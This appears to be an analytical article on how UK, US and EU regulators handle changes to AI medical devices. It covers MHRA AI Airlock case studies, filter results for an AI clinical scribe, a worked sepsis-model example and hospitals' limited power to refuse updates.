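UK device regulations date from 2002, before anyone proposed change plans for AI. Through a programme called the AI Airlock, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been examining how these regulations should apply to AI. Companies in the programme test products and regulatory ideas with the agency's advice. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes three projects on change plans and surveillance after release: an NHS England tool for summarising records, and two commercial products, Eye2Gene and DeepX AI. The participants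 ran the tests and wrote the case studies, and the findings are not MHRA policy.

Another participant, TORTUS AI, examined the problem of tools gradually going beyond their intended purpose, which any such plan would have to address. Its AI scribe, like Hyperscribe, turns consultations into clinical notes. UK rules place it in Class I, the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers certify their own products. The scribe could belong in a higher class if it began to suggest diagnoses, whether because the company added a feature or because the model's behaviour changed unintentionally.

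The company tested a safety filter that checks each note for invented content. It measured how many passages went beyond the tool's purpose, first in simulated consultations and then in real ones.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Real consultations | 2.9% | 1.3% |

The filter removed most of these passages in the simulation but only about half in real use. If a note had 20 passages and the errors occurred independently, the remaining 1.3% error rate would leave at least one error in 23% of notes, compared with 44% without the filter.

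A second filter blocked instructions that conflicted with the tool's purpose. It worked well when testers typed in such instructions but made little difference in practice, probably because clinicians rarely do so. Both results are reason for caution about using simulated data to approve an update. TORTUS was testing its own product, so an independent check would make the figures more convincing.

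The company acknowledges that there is no established way to detect when a scribe has moved beyond its purpose. No outside body reviews how a manufacturer monitors a self-certified Class I device, so the manufacturer alone decides whether a new language model has changed what the tool does. Manufacturers rely largely on clinicians to read every note before saving it, which is in effect the main outside check on an update.

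### One sepsis device under three sets of rules

Suppose a supplier retrains a sepsis model that counts as a medical device, and a hospital then raises the model's alert threshold because nurses are still getting too many alerts. In this example, 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis.

| | Cases caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 300 |
| Retrained model, supplier's threshold | 79 | 220 |
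| Retrained model, hospital's threshold | 70 | 130 |

In the United States, a supplier can release a retrained version without applying to the FDA again if its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers retraining and its tests show that the loss of sensitivity is within the permitted margin. Otherwise, it will probably need to apply. The hospital can raise the threshold within the range the labelling allows. Beyond that range, the supplier's evidence no longer applies to the device as the hospital is using it, and the FDA's guidance on change plans, which is addressed to manufacturers, does not settle the hospital's obligations.

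**European Union.** The supplier must find out whether its notified body has to approve the retrained model under device law. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the supplier will also have to show that it planned the change in the original assessment or that the change is not substantial. The hospital remains a deployer if the instructions allow the new threshold; otherwise, it risks becoming responsible for the modified device.

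**United Kingdom.** The supplier of a device above Class I may need an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, to review a significant change. The supplier of a Class I device would do that review itself. In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires hospitals to manage the clinical risks of health software when they introduce or modify it, and to appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer. Hospitals should therefore inform that clinician of both the new version and the new threshold.

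In this example, the supplier's retraining leads to one more missed case and the hospital's threshold change leads to another nine, yet the retraining gets more outside attention under all three regimes. That is partly sensible, because the hospital knows how many alerts its staff can handle. But the hospital should tell the supplier about the new threshold. Otherwise, a supplier monitoring the device could mistake the fall from 79 detected cases to 70 for a fault in the retrained model and retrain it again.

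### Faster repairs and less outside review

The case for approving changes in advance is strongest when a model is already failing. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which only seven of 35 European notified bodies offered an audit within a year. A breast-screening service whose recalls tripled after a software upgrade could not wait that long. It would have to switch the AI off or keep using a version known to be wrong.

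The FDA judges the manufacturer's method before any new version exists, and the manufacturer, rather than the FDA, then decides whether each version has passed. When the manufacturer later submits another application, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes made under the approved plan but does not intend to review their adequacy again. The manufacturer keeps the test results on file, and inspectors can ask for them.

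US law limits how far an unreviewed change can spread to other devices. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. A competitor using this route must compare its product with the version of the older device that the FDA authorised, not with one the manufacturer later changed under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared that version too.

How much hospitals lose depends mainly on the quality of the plan. A rule that accepted any measured gain would allow false improvements like those Sunaryono found, and a low minimum for specificity could let false alarms multiply, as it did in the AEGIS simulation. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity, but hospitals may never see the answers.

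Lee and colleagues expect the American approach to work best in well-resourced hospitals, because it depends on good data and monitoring after release. They think the European approach is more predictable but more likely to leave outdated models in use. A reasonable compromise would be to approve routine recalibration and retraining in advance, with fixed inputs and separate test patients, and to keep outside review for changes that alter what the device does. Publishing the results of each update would restore some of the lost scrutiny with little extra work, since the manufacturer already has to produce them.

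### Refusing a version

None of the three regimes gives a hospital a general right to keep the old version of a device. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can opt out of an update and whether there is a plan to roll it back, but requires neither. The EU's AI Act will protect the power to disregard an output and stop a system. In England, a clinical safety officer can object to a new version before the hospital installs it. This is the closest any of these rules comes to physician approval, but the officer cannot make the supplier maintain the old version.

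An unlimited right to refuse updates would also be dangerous. If a hospital rejects an update that fixes a fault causing missed cases, its patients remain exposed to that fault. Suppliers also cannot support every old version forever, especially when they depend on another company's model.

A hospital that wants more control has to put it in the contract. It could ask for the acceptance criteria in the supplier's change plan, results from its own patients before each update, and a fixed period in which it can keep or restore the previous version. US accreditation guidance advises hospitals to set up a way to receive suppliers' notices of changes, and these notices are far more useful if they arrive while the hospital can still refuse the change.
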